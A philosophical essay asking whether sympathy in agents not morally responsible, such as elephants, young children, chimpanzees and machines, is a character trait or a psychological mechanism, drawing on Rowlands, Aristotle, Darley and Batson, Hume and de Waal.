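# Sympathy as a character trait or as a psychological mechanism in agents that are not morally responsible

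## What sympathy is, and what it means to lack moral responsibility

Sympathy is concern for another individual because things are going badly for them. People attribute it to one another, to small children, to animals such as dogs and elephants, and lately, more controversially, to machines. Adults can usually be morally praised or blamed for how they respond to someone in trouble, but most philosophers think small children, animals and machines cannot. This raises the question of whether calling them "sympathetic" describes a lasting disposition to feel and act in certain ways or the inner process that produces the feeling and the act.

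Douglas-Hamilton, Bhalla and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioural reactions of elephants towards a dying and deceased matriarch*, describe an unusually well-documented case from Samburu National Reserve in Kenya, where Save the Elephants tracks about 900 individually known animals. On the evening of 10 October 2003, its researchers came across Eleanor, the matriarch of a family they called the First Ladies, dragging a swollen trunk along the ground. At 6:21 she fell. Two minutes later Grace, the matriarch of a different family, approached fast with her tail raised and the glands at her temples streaming. She touched Eleanor with her trunk and foot, then lifted her back onto her feet with her tusks. Eleanor stood for a few seconds. Grace pushed her to get her walking, but Eleanor fell again. Grace kept nudging and pushing her, calling and looking "very stressed". Grace's own family left, but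 she stayed for at least another hour as night fell. Eleanor died at about eleven the next morning.

Eleanor and Grace were not close, and nothing suggested that they were kin. The researchers measured companionship with an association index, which is the number of sightings of two elephants together divided by the number of sightings of either. The index was 0.10 for Eleanor and Grace, compared with 0.62 to 0.89 for Eleanor and the adult females of her own family.

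So we would like to say that Grace was sympathetic. This could describe an episode, in which Grace felt concern for Eleanor that evening. It could describe a trait, that Grace tends to mind when others are in trouble and to do something about it. Or it could describe a process in Grace that takes in the signs of another elephant's distress and turns them into feeling and helping, as it did that evening. Her streaming glands and calls are evidence about the episode. To judge whether she had the trait, we would want records of other evenings and other elephants in difficulty, which the field report doesn't have for Grace. To study the process, we would have to vary the signs of distress and see which ones moved her. Two days later Grace came back with her family and stood silently by the carcass, apparently no longer distressed. Any episode of sympathy was over by then, but she could still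 have had the trait.

Mark Rowlands, a philosopher at the University of Miami who regularly uses Grace as an example, has interpreted her behaviour in more than one way. In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, an article in the Spanish journal *Dilemata*, Rowlands (2012) remarks that if Grace were human we would not hesitate to attribute emotions such as compassion or sympathy to her. In *Virtue Ethics and Animals*, Rowlands (2012) says that if Grace were human, the same behaviour would be partial evidence of "the virtue of compassion", which one would have to check against her dealings with others. His retellings also differ from the field report. In *Good Dog?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Grace returns the next morning with an elephant called Maui and both try to raise Eleanor. Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues report that Maui was at the body that day, but do not place Grace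 there. The difference matters because returning to help the next morning would have been a small piece of evidence that Grace had a lasting trait.

### Sympathy and its neighbours

Three other responses are easy to confuse with sympathy. Empathy is sharing, imagining or understanding another's emotional state, with or without concern for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) illustrates empathy without sympathy with a person who shares another's misery but thinks the other person deserves it. Emotional contagion is catching another's emotion without needing to think about their mind, as when one baby's crying makes the other babies in a ward cry. Personal distress is discomfort at another's suffering that leads one to seek one's own relief. In the parable of the Good Samaritan, a priest and a Levite cross the road to avoid a man whom robbers have left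 for dead. On one reading in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics*, the sight overwhelmed them and they dealt with their distress by getting away.

Personal distress can produce behaviour that looks like sympathy, which is a particular problem for people who study animals. In experiments in the 1960s, rhesus monkeys went hungry when taking food would have given another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, they may simply have found its reaction harder to bear than hunger.

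Authors disagree on how to use "sympathy" and "empathy", partly for historical reasons. English had no word "empathy" until the Cornell psychologist Edward Titchener coined it, in lectures published in 1909, to translate the German *Einfühlung*, roughly "feeling one's way into". David Hume and Adam Smith, writing in the eighteenth century, had only "sympathy". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists four senses of it in Hume alone: the passing of feelings from one mind to another, the same thing without any thought of the other person as the source, the power of suggestion, and something close to benevolence. Only the last resembles sympathy as concern. In the Standard Ebooks text of the *Treatise*, Hume observes that dogs hunt with more spirit in a pack and attributes this to "nothing but" sympathy. None of the dogs is in trouble, so this is not sympathy as concern. A modern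 psychologist would call it emotional contagion.

Writers still use "sympathy" and "empathy" in different ways. Some define sympathy to include helping the other person, or even approving of them, and treat empathy as a fairly neutral way to learn what someone feels. Others use "empathy" for everything that Hume and Smith discussed. A finding about "empathy" in animals may therefore be about concern, contagion, or neither, and one has to look at what the animals did to tell which.

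### Episodes, dispositions and what lies beneath them

Emotion words can refer to a disposition or an episode. Someone who is afraid of flying still has that fear while asleep in bed, even though they are not feeling afraid. This lasting fear is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. The fear the same person feels during take-off is an episode, with a beginning and an end. Sympathy can also take both forms. A father's sympathy for his sick daughter can last for months, including during meetings and meals when he does not think of her, and he can feel a pang of sympathy when he passes the hospital.

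A character trait is broader than a disposition of that kind, which concerns only one child. It is a stable disposition of a person or animal to act, feel and judge in a characteristic way, whoever is in trouble. A virtue is a morally good character trait in which the acting, feeling and judging belong together, so someone who helps reliably but only for fear of gossip lacks the virtue.

Philosophers and psychologists use "mechanism" to mean the organised inner process that takes in signs of another's state and produces feeling and behaviour. The causal basis of a disposition is the inner structure that gives something that disposition. A wine glass, for example, is fragile because of how its molecules bond, so the bonding is the causal basis of its fragility. If a mechanism can likewise be the causal basis of sympathy, then describing sympathy as a trait can be compatible with explaining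 it by a mechanism, though knowing about the trait would still be different from knowing about the mechanism.

### Patients, subjects and agents

A moral patient is a being to whom others can owe moral duties, and whose interests ought to count when people make decisions that affect it. Someone who goes on holiday and leaves the cat without water wrongs the cat. A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, so others may praise or blame it. For example, they may blame a neighbour who promised to fill the cat's bowl and did not bother.

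Rowlands adds a third category to this familiar pair, the moral subject, which is a being that at least sometimes acts for moral reasons. The definition does not mention responsibility. A two-year-old who carries her blanket to a crying playmate because he is unhappy would qualify, and Rowlands argues that Grace might too. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whom Rowlands quotes, instead calls some animals moral agents because their actions manifest virtues. Rowlands thinks this wording is unfortunate because he takes agency to imply being open to praise and blame.

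A dog whose tail sweeps a cup off the table is responsible for the breakage in the sense that it caused it, but it isn't morally responsible. Moral responsibility has two senses, attributability and accountability. Someone is responsible for an act in the sense of attributability when the act reflects well or badly on them. If a man steps round a fallen cyclist because he wants to reach the café before the queue builds up, the act reflects badly on him because it expresses indifference. Philosophers call the goodwill, ill will or indifference that an act expresses its quality of will. Someone is accountable for an act when others may also ask them for an explanation and blame them if it is a poor one, as the cat's owner may do with the neighbour who neglected it.

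An act can reflect well on someone even if nobody could have held her accountable for not doing it. A passenger who gives up her seat to a tired stranger shows something good about herself, although the stranger had no claim to the seat. People who say that animals are not responsible mostly mean that animals are not accountable for what they do. Whether what the elephant Grace did can reflect well on her is a separate and much less obvious question.

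### Who lacks responsibility, and for what reason

Animals, small children, some people with severe impairments, and current machines are usually thought to lack moral responsibility, but for different reasons.

An agent may lack moral responsibility because it lacks understanding or control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have traditionally denied moral agency to young children and to adults with severe cognitive disabilities because these groups have a limited grasp of what their actions imply. A man with a brain injury, by contrast, may know that a remark will hurt someone and still be unable to hold it back. Chimpanzees can inhibit their impulses and foresee many of the consequences of their actions, so the case for excusing them has to rest mainly on limited understanding, or on an inability to ask whether they ought to act on their inclinations.

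Another reason concerns the practice of blaming more than the agent's own psychology. Medieval European courts put animals on trial and executed some of them, and hardly anyone wants to go back to that. Rowlands notes in The Philosophers' Magazine that when a dog kills a child, the authorities destroy it for safety and not as a punishment. Perhaps humans and dogs share no practice in which blame would make sense. On a variant of this view, chimpanzees might hold one another to their group's standards, but humans would have no standing to do so.

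Machines fit this scheme badly. A chatbot can competently explain why cruelty is wrong when asked, whether or not it understands the explanation, and people harmed by its advice complain to the company. A more basic doubt is whether it has a mind at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a mindless automaton could not be a moral creature however well it behaved.

These differences matter because an agent is excused only while the reason for the excuse holds. The two-year-old will grow up, whereas no one expects Grace to acquire what she lacks. Some philosophers hold children responsible even before they grow up, though only in certain social settings.

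### Kindness and patience on a list of emotions

Writers on animal morality often shift between treating sympathy as an episode, a trait and a process. The shift is easier to see in Rowlands's work because he defines his terms.

A moral emotion is one whose object is morally relevant, such as another's suffering or unfair treatment. Rowlands gives a stricter definition, on which an emotion is "morally laden" if there is a proposition *p* that makes a moral claim and must be true if the emotion is not misplaced. In his example, Smith is indignant that Jones snubbed him. If Jones did not snub him, Smith's indignation is mistaken about the facts. If she did, but he deserved it because he had been insufferable, his indignation is misplaced. For it not to be misplaced, "Jones wronged me by snubbing me" must be true. In Grace's case, *p* would be something like "Eleanor's suffering is bad". Neither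 Smith nor Grace needs to be able to think the relevant proposition.

Indignation and sympathy fit this definition well, but some other items on the list fit less well. The *Dilemata* article includes compassion, sympathy, tolerance, jealousy, malice and resentment among the emotional states that might move an animal. Rowlands's book *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012) lists compassion, sympathy, grief, empathy, kindness and tolerance, according to its review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Good Dog?* lists kindness, toleration and patience. Most people would call kindness, tolerance and patience traits. Calling a teacher patient, for example, describes what she is like rather than what she is feeling at a particular moment.

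The *Dilemata* article, a Spanish translation printed without the original's footnotes, doesn't comment on this. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Rowlands explains that kindness, toleration and patience are forms of concern, which he defines as "emotional states that have as their focus the wellbeing of another". This looks more like a stipulation than an argument, and it fits poorly with his own account of emotions, on which we can report an emotion's content in a that-clause. We can say that Smith is indignant *that* Jones snubbed him, but "patient" doesn't take a that-clause.

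Rowlands's evidence also points to a trait. He describes two dogs, Nina and Tess, who for about a year put up with a small boy who crawled over them, kicked them and stuck a finger in their eyes every day. A year of such patience is the kind of evidence from which we infer a trait. It is partly evidence of emotions that did not occur, since being patient includes not getting angry. He also quotes other dog owners, who use trait words such as "gentle", "trustworthy" and "vicious". He points out that these words are useful when a strange dog is bearing down on you. They would hardly be useful then if they described only a passing feeling.

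The process reading also appears in Rowlands's *Dilemata* article. Rowlands first credits a fictional man, modelled on the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, with a "stable disposition" to feel and act well, but by the end what matters for both the man and Grace is that a "reliable mechanism" produces the emotions. The elephant researchers use the terms just as loosely. Douglas-Hamilton and colleagues call helping the sick a "trait", meaning a feature of a species and not of one animal's character. They also list compassion among the emotions that elephants may share with humans, and contrast compassion with a response to "a simple trigger stimulus".

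None of this damages Rowlands's main thesis. A moral subject has to act for moral reasons only *sometimes*, so a single episode of the right sort would be enough, whatever one decides about patience. But that decision does matter for what else we can conclude about the animal. In *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, the philosopher Nicolas Delon asks whether we appraise the act, the motivations or the character if animals can act for moral reasons. We have an obvious reason to care about the answer when judging a responsible adult, because a good character deserves a kind of credit that a well-functioning process does not. That reason may not apply to Grace, and perhaps no other reason replaces it.

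Suppose two people agree about everything Grace did and felt on 10 October 2003. One thinks she has a sympathetic character, and the other thinks a certain kind of process took place in her that evening. Should they expect different things of her the next time an elephant falls, or treat her differently in the meantime? More generally, for agents who are not morally responsible, does anything we should believe or do depend on which view is right?

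## Sympathy as a character trait

Philosophers who treat sympathy as a trait mostly use a division from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle sorts what is in the soul into passions, faculties and states of character, and asks which of them virtue is. Passions are feelings accompanied by pleasure or pain, such as anger, fear, envy and pity. Pity is the closest of those he lists to sympathy. Faculties make us capable of having such feelings, and states of character make us "stand well or badly" towards them. Someone who gets angry too violently or too weakly stands badly towards anger, and the same goes for pity. A nurse who pities a patient this afternoon has a passion. She had the faculty of pity even last week, when she pitied nobody. If she generally pities the right people, and about as strongly as she should, she has a good state of character.

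Aristotle concludes that virtues are states of character by ruling out passions and faculties. We do not praise a man for feeling fear or blame him for simply feeling angry, though we may blame him for the way in which he is angry. We do praise and blame people for their virtues and vices, so these cannot be passions. They cannot be faculties either, because we do not praise people for merely being able to feel something. Aristotle adds that virtues involve choice, while we feel anger and fear without choosing to, and that we have our faculties by nature but are not made good or bad by nature.

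The trait reading ties sympathy to responsibility from the start, because it uses praise and blame to separate character from the rest of a creature's psychology. Anyone who accepts this test and thinks it makes no sense to praise or blame an elephant can conclude that elephants have no virtues without any evidence about how elephants behave. The argument that virtue requires choice leads to the same conclusion, because Aristotle says in Book III of the Nicomachean Ethics that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose.

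However, the argument rules out only virtues. An elephant could still have a lasting tendency to be moved by others' trouble. Aristotle also uses "praise" more widely elsewhere. In Book I he says we praise a strong man or a good runner for being of a certain kind. In Book II he credits a horse with excellence if it runs well, carries its rider and stands firm when the enemy attacks, although nobody thinks a horse is morally responsible for bolting.

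### Natural virtue

In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts virtue in the strict sense with "natural virtue", which creatures that do not choose can also have. People seem to be just, brave or self-controlled "from the very moment of birth", and children and animals have natural dispositions to these qualities too. Without reason, though, such dispositions are "evidently hurtful", much as a strong body that moves without sight can fall badly. For example, a four-year-old who feels sorry for a dog begging under the table might give it her chocolate, not knowing that chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Her concern is real, but greater sympathy would only have led her to give the dog more chocolate and do it more harm.

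She lacks practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for and how to bring it about. If she acquires it, Aristotle thinks, her state will resemble what it was but will now be virtue in the strict sense. He also thinks that a creature can have one natural virtue and lack another, whereas anyone with practical wisdom has all the strict virtues. Grace, the elephant who tried to lift the dying matriarch Eleanor, could therefore be naturally compassionate even if she were also a coward and a bully.

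Natural virtue fits awkwardly into the threefold division. It is more than a faculty, since it is a tendency towards certain feelings and acts and not just the capacity for them. But it is less than the states of character in Book II, which people acquire by repeatedly acting in a certain way. A sympathetic elephant or toddler seems to belong in this in-between category. Natural virtue is a trait that is good to have and that nobody has to be responsible for.

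### Testing Grace against a definition

Rowlands defines a moral virtue as a character trait that is morally good, admirable or otherwise praiseworthy. The trait consists of a relatively stable set of behavioural dispositions within a "milieu" of fitting judgments and emotions. An honest woman, for example, doesn't steal, hands in lost money whenever she finds it, and is appalled by dishonesty in herself and others.

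Grace easily passes the first part, since a tendency to help the dying is good. The second part requires many occasions and more than one type of action. Grace did several different things for Eleanor, but all on one evening.

The third part is harder to apply. Grace's calls and evident stress fit the emotions that should accompany sympathy, but Rowlands also holds that having a virtue involves abhorring the corresponding vice. Grace stayed when her own family walked off, and we cannot tell from her calls whether she thought any worse of them for leaving.

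The same article contains another test, which Rowlands devised for humans. He argues that people are not truly kind, loyal or compassionate if they behave that way only towards those who can help or hurt them, since self-interest would better explain their behaviour. A dying matriarch from another family could not repay Grace, or make trouble for her if she left. This counts against self-interest as the explanation for what Grace did, though it can't show that she would do it again.

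The field report supports the claim that Grace acted as a compassionate elephant would, but only weakly supports the claim that she is compassionate.

### Three obstacles

Rowlands believes that some animals are virtuous, and defends this view at length in *Can Animals Be Moral?* In the article he only lists the obstacles to it, and he thinks its other defenders have underestimated them.

Those allies, Evelyn Pluhar and DeGrazia, raise a problem about responsibility because they speak of moral agency in animals, a term Rowlands resists because it invites praise and blame. But this is more a problem for the word "agent" than for the word "virtue". By Rowlands's definition, the trait need only be good *or* admirable *or* praiseworthy, and a trait may be good even if its owner deserves no credit for it.

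The reflection condition, as Rowlands calls it, comes from Aristotle's account of acting virtuously, as opposed to merely doing what a virtuous person would do. In Rowlands's formulation, an agent who expresses a virtue must be able to understand that her action is an instance of that virtue, and must perform it because she understands this and wishes to be virtuous. Grace presumably had no such thought.

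But Aristotle probably does not ask for quite so much. In W. D. Ross's translation, he requires that the agent have knowledge, choose the acts "for their own sakes", and act from a firm and unchangeable character. These requirements do not include a wish to be virtuous. A man who pulls a stranger out of a river because the stranger is drowning has chosen the rescue for its own sake. If he did it to be a brave person, we would probably think a little less of him. Grace may still fail this weaker condition, because it requires choice, but she does not fail it just because she lacks the concept of compassion.

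Practical wisdom is the remaining obstacle. Aristotle says that getting angry and giving money away are easy, but choosing the right recipient, amount, moment, purpose and manner is hard. Rowlands imagines a critic asking what evidence there is that Grace had more than natural virtue. Her behaviour is ambiguous. A large animal that stays down is in danger from its own weight, so trying to get Eleanor back on her feet was sensible. But Grace kept pushing after Eleanor fell again, which may have been persistence or the blind strength that Aristotle warns about.

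Rowlands suspects that all these obstacles rest on a demand for control over one's own motives, and he thinks such control is an illusion. That claim bears on how an animal could act from sympathy without being responsible.

### Whether empathy can be a virtue

There is a parallel dispute about whether empathy is a virtue in humans. Heather Battaly argues in *Is Empathy a Virtue?* (2011) that it is not. According to Simmons's reconstruction in *In Defense of the Moral Significance of Empathy* (2013), she reasons that we must have some control over our virtues, since we hold people accountable for acting on them. This excludes empathy that simply happens to us and leaves perspective-taking, the deliberate effort to imagine how things are for someone else, which is a skill rather than a virtue.

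Battaly separates skills from virtues in two ways. First, a skill is an ability, whereas a virtue is a disposition to act. She imagines an experienced therapist who is bored by the end of the day and does not bother to take her last client's perspective, though she is as good at it as ever. By contrast, someone who does not bother to face danger when he ought to is not brave. Second, virtues aim at the good, whereas a skill can serve any purpose. For example, a con artist needs to be very good at imagining what his victims feel.

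Simmons accepts most of this but denies that it applies to "empathetic concern", by which he means empathy with others' concern for their own basic well-being. A murderer who feels nothing for his victim lacks this concern, rather than having it and not using it. Empathetic concern is therefore a disposition, unlike perspective-taking, and it aims at the other's good, so it is what this report calls sympathy. Battaly and Simmons are largely talking about different things, and both could be right. The disposition to be concerned for others may be a virtue even if the capacity to understand their feelings is not.

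Simmons thinks that empathy and concern are closely connected. Suffering includes disliking one's pain and wanting it to stop, so anyone who fully shares another's suffering must share that dislike, which already amounts to concern. Personal distress seems to be a counterexample. Someone who turns off the television during a report on a famine seems to have caught the suffering but to want only to be rid of it himself. Simmons replies that such a person stops empathising at the moment he stops being concerned. That may be so, but it makes the claim hard to test, because any failure of concern will count as a failure of empathy.

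Applying Simmons's account to animals raises a further difficulty. He writes that the empathetic person helps because she "believes it is good in itself", and then explains this as caring about others' well-being for their own sake, which is different. Believing that helping is good requires some idea of goodness, which brings back the reflection condition. But Grace might well care about another for her own sake without that belief, since such caring may require only being moved by the other's trouble and wanting it to end.

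Songhorian (2021), in *Is Empathic Regulation a Moral Virtue?*, sides with Battaly and adopts a deliberately narrow definition of empathy, as an affective state that somewhat resembles another person's and is caused by observing or imagining that person's state. Empathy in this sense is morally neutral. A sadist can use it, and it comes more easily towards people who are near, familiar or physically similar to us. In her view, learning to regulate empathy, by increasing it for strangers and reducing it for those we love, is an enabling condition for virtues such as sympathy and compassion, but is not itself a virtue. People who lack empathy may reach the same virtues by some other route.

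It is hard to picture an elephant correcting her feelings for partiality, but Grace stayed with a near stranger after her own family had left, which is less partial than we would expect of a creature with unregulated empathy. Songhorian would have another reason not to call Grace's sympathy a virtue, because she finds it hard to call something a virtue if the subject has no control, responsibility or awareness. Battaly's first premise is similar. One side of a debate that isn't about animals therefore still connects virtue with accountability.

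Empathy can make people partial. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about a terminally ill child and let them move her up a waiting list, ahead of children who were sicker or had waited longer. Of the participants asked to imagine how she felt, 73 percent moved her up, compared with a minority of the others. Critics of empathy, such as Paul Bloom and Jesse Prinz, use results like this to argue that we should keep empathy out of moral decisions.

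Such results count against empathy as a whole only if it is a fixed trait, meaning that nothing anyone does can change how a person responds to a given situation. A virtue is also a trait, but people acquire it over time and can improve it, so we should expect them to get it wrong often. Training does seem to change how people respond to suffering. When the neuroscientist Olga Klimecki and colleagues showed volunteers films of people in distress, training in empathy made the volunteers feel worse, and later training in compassion increased their positive feelings. Nobody knows whether Grace's concern is more like a fixed temperament or a cultivated virtue, or whether she learned any of it from older elephants.

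### Measuring a sympathetic person

Psychologists usually measure the trait by asking people about themselves. The most widely used questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the American psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980. Respondents rate on a five-point scale how well each of its 28 statements describes them. Davis divided the statements into four groups of seven. Perspective-taking covers the tendency to adopt others' points of view, and fantasy covers the tendency to imagine oneself in the place of fictional characters. Empathic concern covers warm feelings for people in trouble, and personal distress covers anxiety and unease in tense situations.

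Only the empathic concern scale measures something like sympathy. Davis's separate scale for personal distress is useful because a single "empathy" score would mix people who want to help with people who want to leave. When he gave the same people the questionnaire again after about two months, the correlations between their first and second scores were roughly 0.6 to 0.8, which is fairly stable for a questionnaire. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. But people may also be consistently wrong about themselves, and Davis's method cannot be used with elephants or two-year-olds.

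In *Consistency and Development of Prosocial Dispositions*, Nancy Eisenberg and colleagues (1999) followed American children from preschool into early adulthood. Those who shared spontaneously at four or five tended to be more helpful and sympathetic many years later. Sharing when another child asked predicted much less. The sample was small and the later measures relied heavily on self-report, but the results suggest that some of a preschooler's sympathetic disposition lasts, and that it is present well before anyone would hold the child accountable.

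### The hurried seminarians

The best-known evidence against stable traits of this kind comes from an experiment on people who had good reason to be helpful. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), John Darley and C. Daniel Batson gave students at Princeton Theological Seminary questionnaires about what religion meant to them. At a later session, each student prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates, and then had to walk to another building to deliver it. The experimenter told some students that they had time to spare, others that they should go straight over, and others that they were already late. On the way, they passed a man working for the experimenters, who was slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

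Of the 40 students in the analysis, 16 offered some kind of help. The rate was 63 percent among those with time to spare, 45 percent in the middle group and 10 percent among those who were late. Students who were about to speak on the parable helped somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students' answers about religion did not predict who would stop.

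The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used this experiment in a challenge to virtue ethics known as situationism. They argued that if such a small change in circumstances matters so much, it is a mistake to explain what people do by their compassion or callousness. Harman doubted that character traits, as ordinarily understood, exist at all. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris allows for "local" traits tied to particular kinds of situation. For instance, a person might be reliably helpful when unhurried without being helpful in general.

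Defenders of character have several answers. One is that virtue is rare, as Aristotle says, so a study of ordinary seminary students tells us little about it. But if virtue is rare, one evening's observation is also weak evidence that an elephant has it. A better answer is that Darley and Batson asked the students about their religious outlook, not their sympathy, and observed each of them only once. Their data therefore cannot show whether a student who stopped would have stopped again the following week.

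It is also a mistake to expect much from a single occasion. Suppose that the correlation between helping on one occasion and helping on another is only 0.2. If we average each person's behaviour over *k* occasions, and compare it with their average over another *k*, the expected correlation is

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between single occasions. With *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 20, *R* is about 0.83. (The formula assumes that all the occasions are equally comparable.) The psychologist Seymour Epstein found this pattern in the late 1970s when he collected people's behaviour and feelings over many days: single days predicted one another poorly, and averages predicted one another well. So a trait can be nearly useless for predicting what someone will do this afternoon and quite informative about what they will do over a year.

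Rowlands's third condition provides another answer, since a virtue includes feelings and judgments as well as acts. Darley and Batson noticed that many of the students who had not stopped seemed upset when they arrived. They suggested that these students were torn between the man in the doorway and the people waiting for them, and that this conflict might explain their behaviour better than callousness. Such students had some of the emotional part of sympathy but failed to act on it. This does not make them compassionate, but it would not be quite accurate to call them unsympathetic.

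I don't think the challenge fails completely, and defenders of character traits don't need it to. Hurry clearly made a large difference, so it matters when predicting whether a stranger will get help. But the experiment does not support the further claim that individuals do not differ in any lasting way.

### Chimpanzees that console

Showing that individual animals differ in sympathy requires observing the same ones many times, and primatologists have done this with chimpanzees. After a fight, a bystander will sometimes go up to the distressed animal and kiss, embrace or groom it. Researchers call this consolation and treat it as a sign of concern. Christine Webb and colleagues (2017), in *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities*, analysed nearly a decade of observations of 44 chimpanzees, covering more than 3,000 conflicts. Some chimpanzees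 consoled others more than their companions did, and these differences were relatively stable as the animals grew up.

This is much better evidence for a trait than anything we have about Grace, and in one respect it is better than questionnaires, because it records what the animals did. It shows the stable behaviour that Rowlands's definition requires, but is less direct evidence of the surrounding emotions and judgments. The chimpanzees that consoled more were also better integrated in their groups, so the researchers may have been partly measuring sociability, since an animal that likes company has more reasons to approach a companion after a fight. Webb and colleagues speak of "empathetic personalities", a reasonable interpretation that goes beyond the counts of kisses and embraces.

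Older chimpanzees consoled less than younger ones, so the trait is how much an animal consoles compared with others, not a fixed amount that it keeps up for life. A chimpanzee that consoles more than its peers as a juvenile may still do so as an adult, even if it consoles less than it used to.

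## Sympathy as a psychological mechanism

Records of kisses and embraces show which chimpanzees console others most often, but not what psychological process leads a chimpanzee to put an arm around a companion it has just seen lose a fight. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, all of which start with some sign that another individual is in trouble or distress. The mechanisms differ in what happens next, and so in whether they produce concern, a copy of the other's feeling, or an urge to get away.

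### Hume: how an idea becomes a feeling

Hume gave the best-known early account of sympathy as a psychological mechanism. *The Strength of Hume's "Weak" Sympathy* (Cunningham, 2004) describes Humean sympathy as a mental mechanism by which one sentient being can come to share another's psychological states. The mechanism relies on Hume's division of the mind's contents into impressions, which include sensations and emotions, and ideas, which are copies of impressions. The two differ only in "force and vivacity", so an idea that becomes lively enough turns into an impression.

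In *Of the love of fame*, Hume describes the steps by which one person comes to feel another's emotion. Suppose a woman's brother comes home with a grey face and a flat voice. From these signs she forms an idea of grief, which she takes to be his. Like everyone, she also has a constant and very lively awareness of herself. Because her brother resembles her, is in the same room and is a blood relation, some of that liveliness passes to her idea of his grief. If enough passes, the idea becomes grief that she feels herself. This takes an instant, and she may not notice any of the steps.

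Hume claims that we sympathise more with people who are similar, near, related or familiar to us. As evidence, he cites the case of gentlemen who lose their money and leave home to do manual work among strangers. Their relatives still despise them, but from far away, and the people nearby who look down on them are not relatives. Hume thinks this contempt hurts less than it would if it came from relatives who lived nearby.

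In *Of the love and hatred of animals*, Hume extends the mechanism to animals. He writes that fear, anger and courage pass from one animal to another without the second knowing what caused them, and that a dog's howling produces "a sensible concern in his fellows". He also notes that animals play with the teeth, claws and horns they fight with, yet avoid hurting their playmates even when they have no reason to fear retaliation. He reports that dogs excite one another even more when hunters join two packs that are strangers to each other, which fits his theory badly because familiarity is supposed to strengthen sympathy. Hume is more cautious about concern in animals than about emotional contagion, and ends by suggesting that envy and malice may be more common among them than pity, which takes more thought and imagination.

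The main difficulty is that Hume's mechanism copies the other person's feeling. A copy of pain is painful, and on Hume's theory we tend to dislike whatever gives us pain, so sympathy should make us dislike people who suffer. Hume raises this objection himself in *Of the mixture of benevolence and anger with compassion and malice*. He replies that the result depends on how strong the sympathy is. Weak sympathy conveys only the present pain and leads to contempt, which he thinks is how people react to moderate poverty. Stronger sympathy makes us imagine the sufferer's whole situation, including how it might improve, and want it to improve. But someone who watches a prisoner being tortured on the rack is too overcome with horror to feel tenderness. Benevolence therefore requires a middling amount of sympathy, and Hume gives no way to tell in advance how much that is.

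Hume also imagines seeing a stranger asleep in a field, about to be trampled by horses. He says he would run to help out of sympathy. But the sleeper does not yet feel any pain or fear for Hume to copy. Hume answers that we can share pains that we merely anticipate. It seems simpler to say that Hume understands that the man is in danger and cares about it.

### Matching states and nested layers

In *Empathy* (2002), the primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed a mechanism similar to Hume's. According to their perception-action model, an animal that attends to another's state automatically activates its own representations of that state, roughly the patterns of brain activity it would have if it were in that state. These representations then prime or produce matching bodily responses, such as a racing heart, unless something inhibits them. The animal doesn't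 have to infer anything or be aware of the process.

In support, *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008) cites a brain-imaging study in which part of the insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain, was active both when people felt disgust and when they saw someone else look disgusted. In another study, people's facial muscles responded to pictures of facial expressions shown too briefly to notice.

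Like Hume's theory, the model implies that similarity and familiarity strengthen the response. It also implies that past experience strengthens it, because an animal has a richer representation of what it has been through. In 1959 the psychologist Russell Church found that rats pressed a bar for food less often when another rat received shocks. The effect was larger in rats that had experienced shocks themselves, and largest in those that had received them at the same time as another rat. But simple conditioning would explain this too, since these last rats had heard another rat squeal when they were in pain themselves. Rats that had never felt a shock also reacted at first, but soon got used to the other rat's distress.

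The model's weakness is that it covers so much. Preston and de Waal define empathy broadly enough to include contagion, sympathy and much helping, and they explain imitation in a similar way. But a matching state does not determine what the animal will do. Rats in two experiments behaved very differently, though both may well have caught a companion's distress. In one experiment of the early 1960s, a rat pressed a bar to lower a squealing companion that was hanging in a harness. In another, a rat whose companion was receiving shocks went to the furthest corner and crouched there without moving.

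De Waal treats the perception-action mechanism as the innermost of several layers, like the smallest in a set of Russian dolls. By itself, this mechanism produces emotional contagion. For example, when an infant rhesus monkey keeps screaming after a punishment, other infants may embrace it or pile on top of it, which de Waal interprets as an attempt to calm themselves. The next layer is sympathetic concern, with consolation as his main example, and it requires the animal to separate its own feelings from the other's and to take in the other's situation. The outermost layer is perspective-taking, which allows "targeted helping", or help that fits what the other needs.

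De Waal illustrates targeted helping with two chimpanzees at Arnhem Zoo. Krom spent over ten minutes trying to pull a tyre containing water off a log, but at least six heavy tyres were in the way. After she gave up, Jakie, a seven-year-old she had once looked after, pushed the tyres off one by one, carried the last one to her without spilling the water, and set it upright in front of her. Jakie could not have learned just from sharing Krom's frustration which tyre she wanted, or that it had to stay upright.

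De Waal claims that the outer layers depend on the inner mechanism, not that it fully explains them. He argues that perspective-taking without any shared emotion could just as easily help a torturer. The crucial step is therefore from contagion to concern, which he attributes to a sharper distinction between self and other. He expected this distinction to accompany the ability to recognise oneself in a mirror, which apes, dolphins and elephants have, and he thought that monkeys hardly ever console each other. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now lists some monkeys, ravens, dogs and horses among the animals that console, and most of these do not reliably pass the mirror test. Either consolation requires less self-awareness than de Waal thought, or the mirror test is a poor measure of self-awareness.

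### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

Ethologists such as Konrad Lorenz observed that a dog losing a fight may bare its throat, and that the winner then usually stops. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the British psychologist James Blair proposed that humans have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism". This mechanism would make an attacker withdraw in response to signs of distress, such as a sad face or crying, even if the attacker didn't understand what the victim was feeling.

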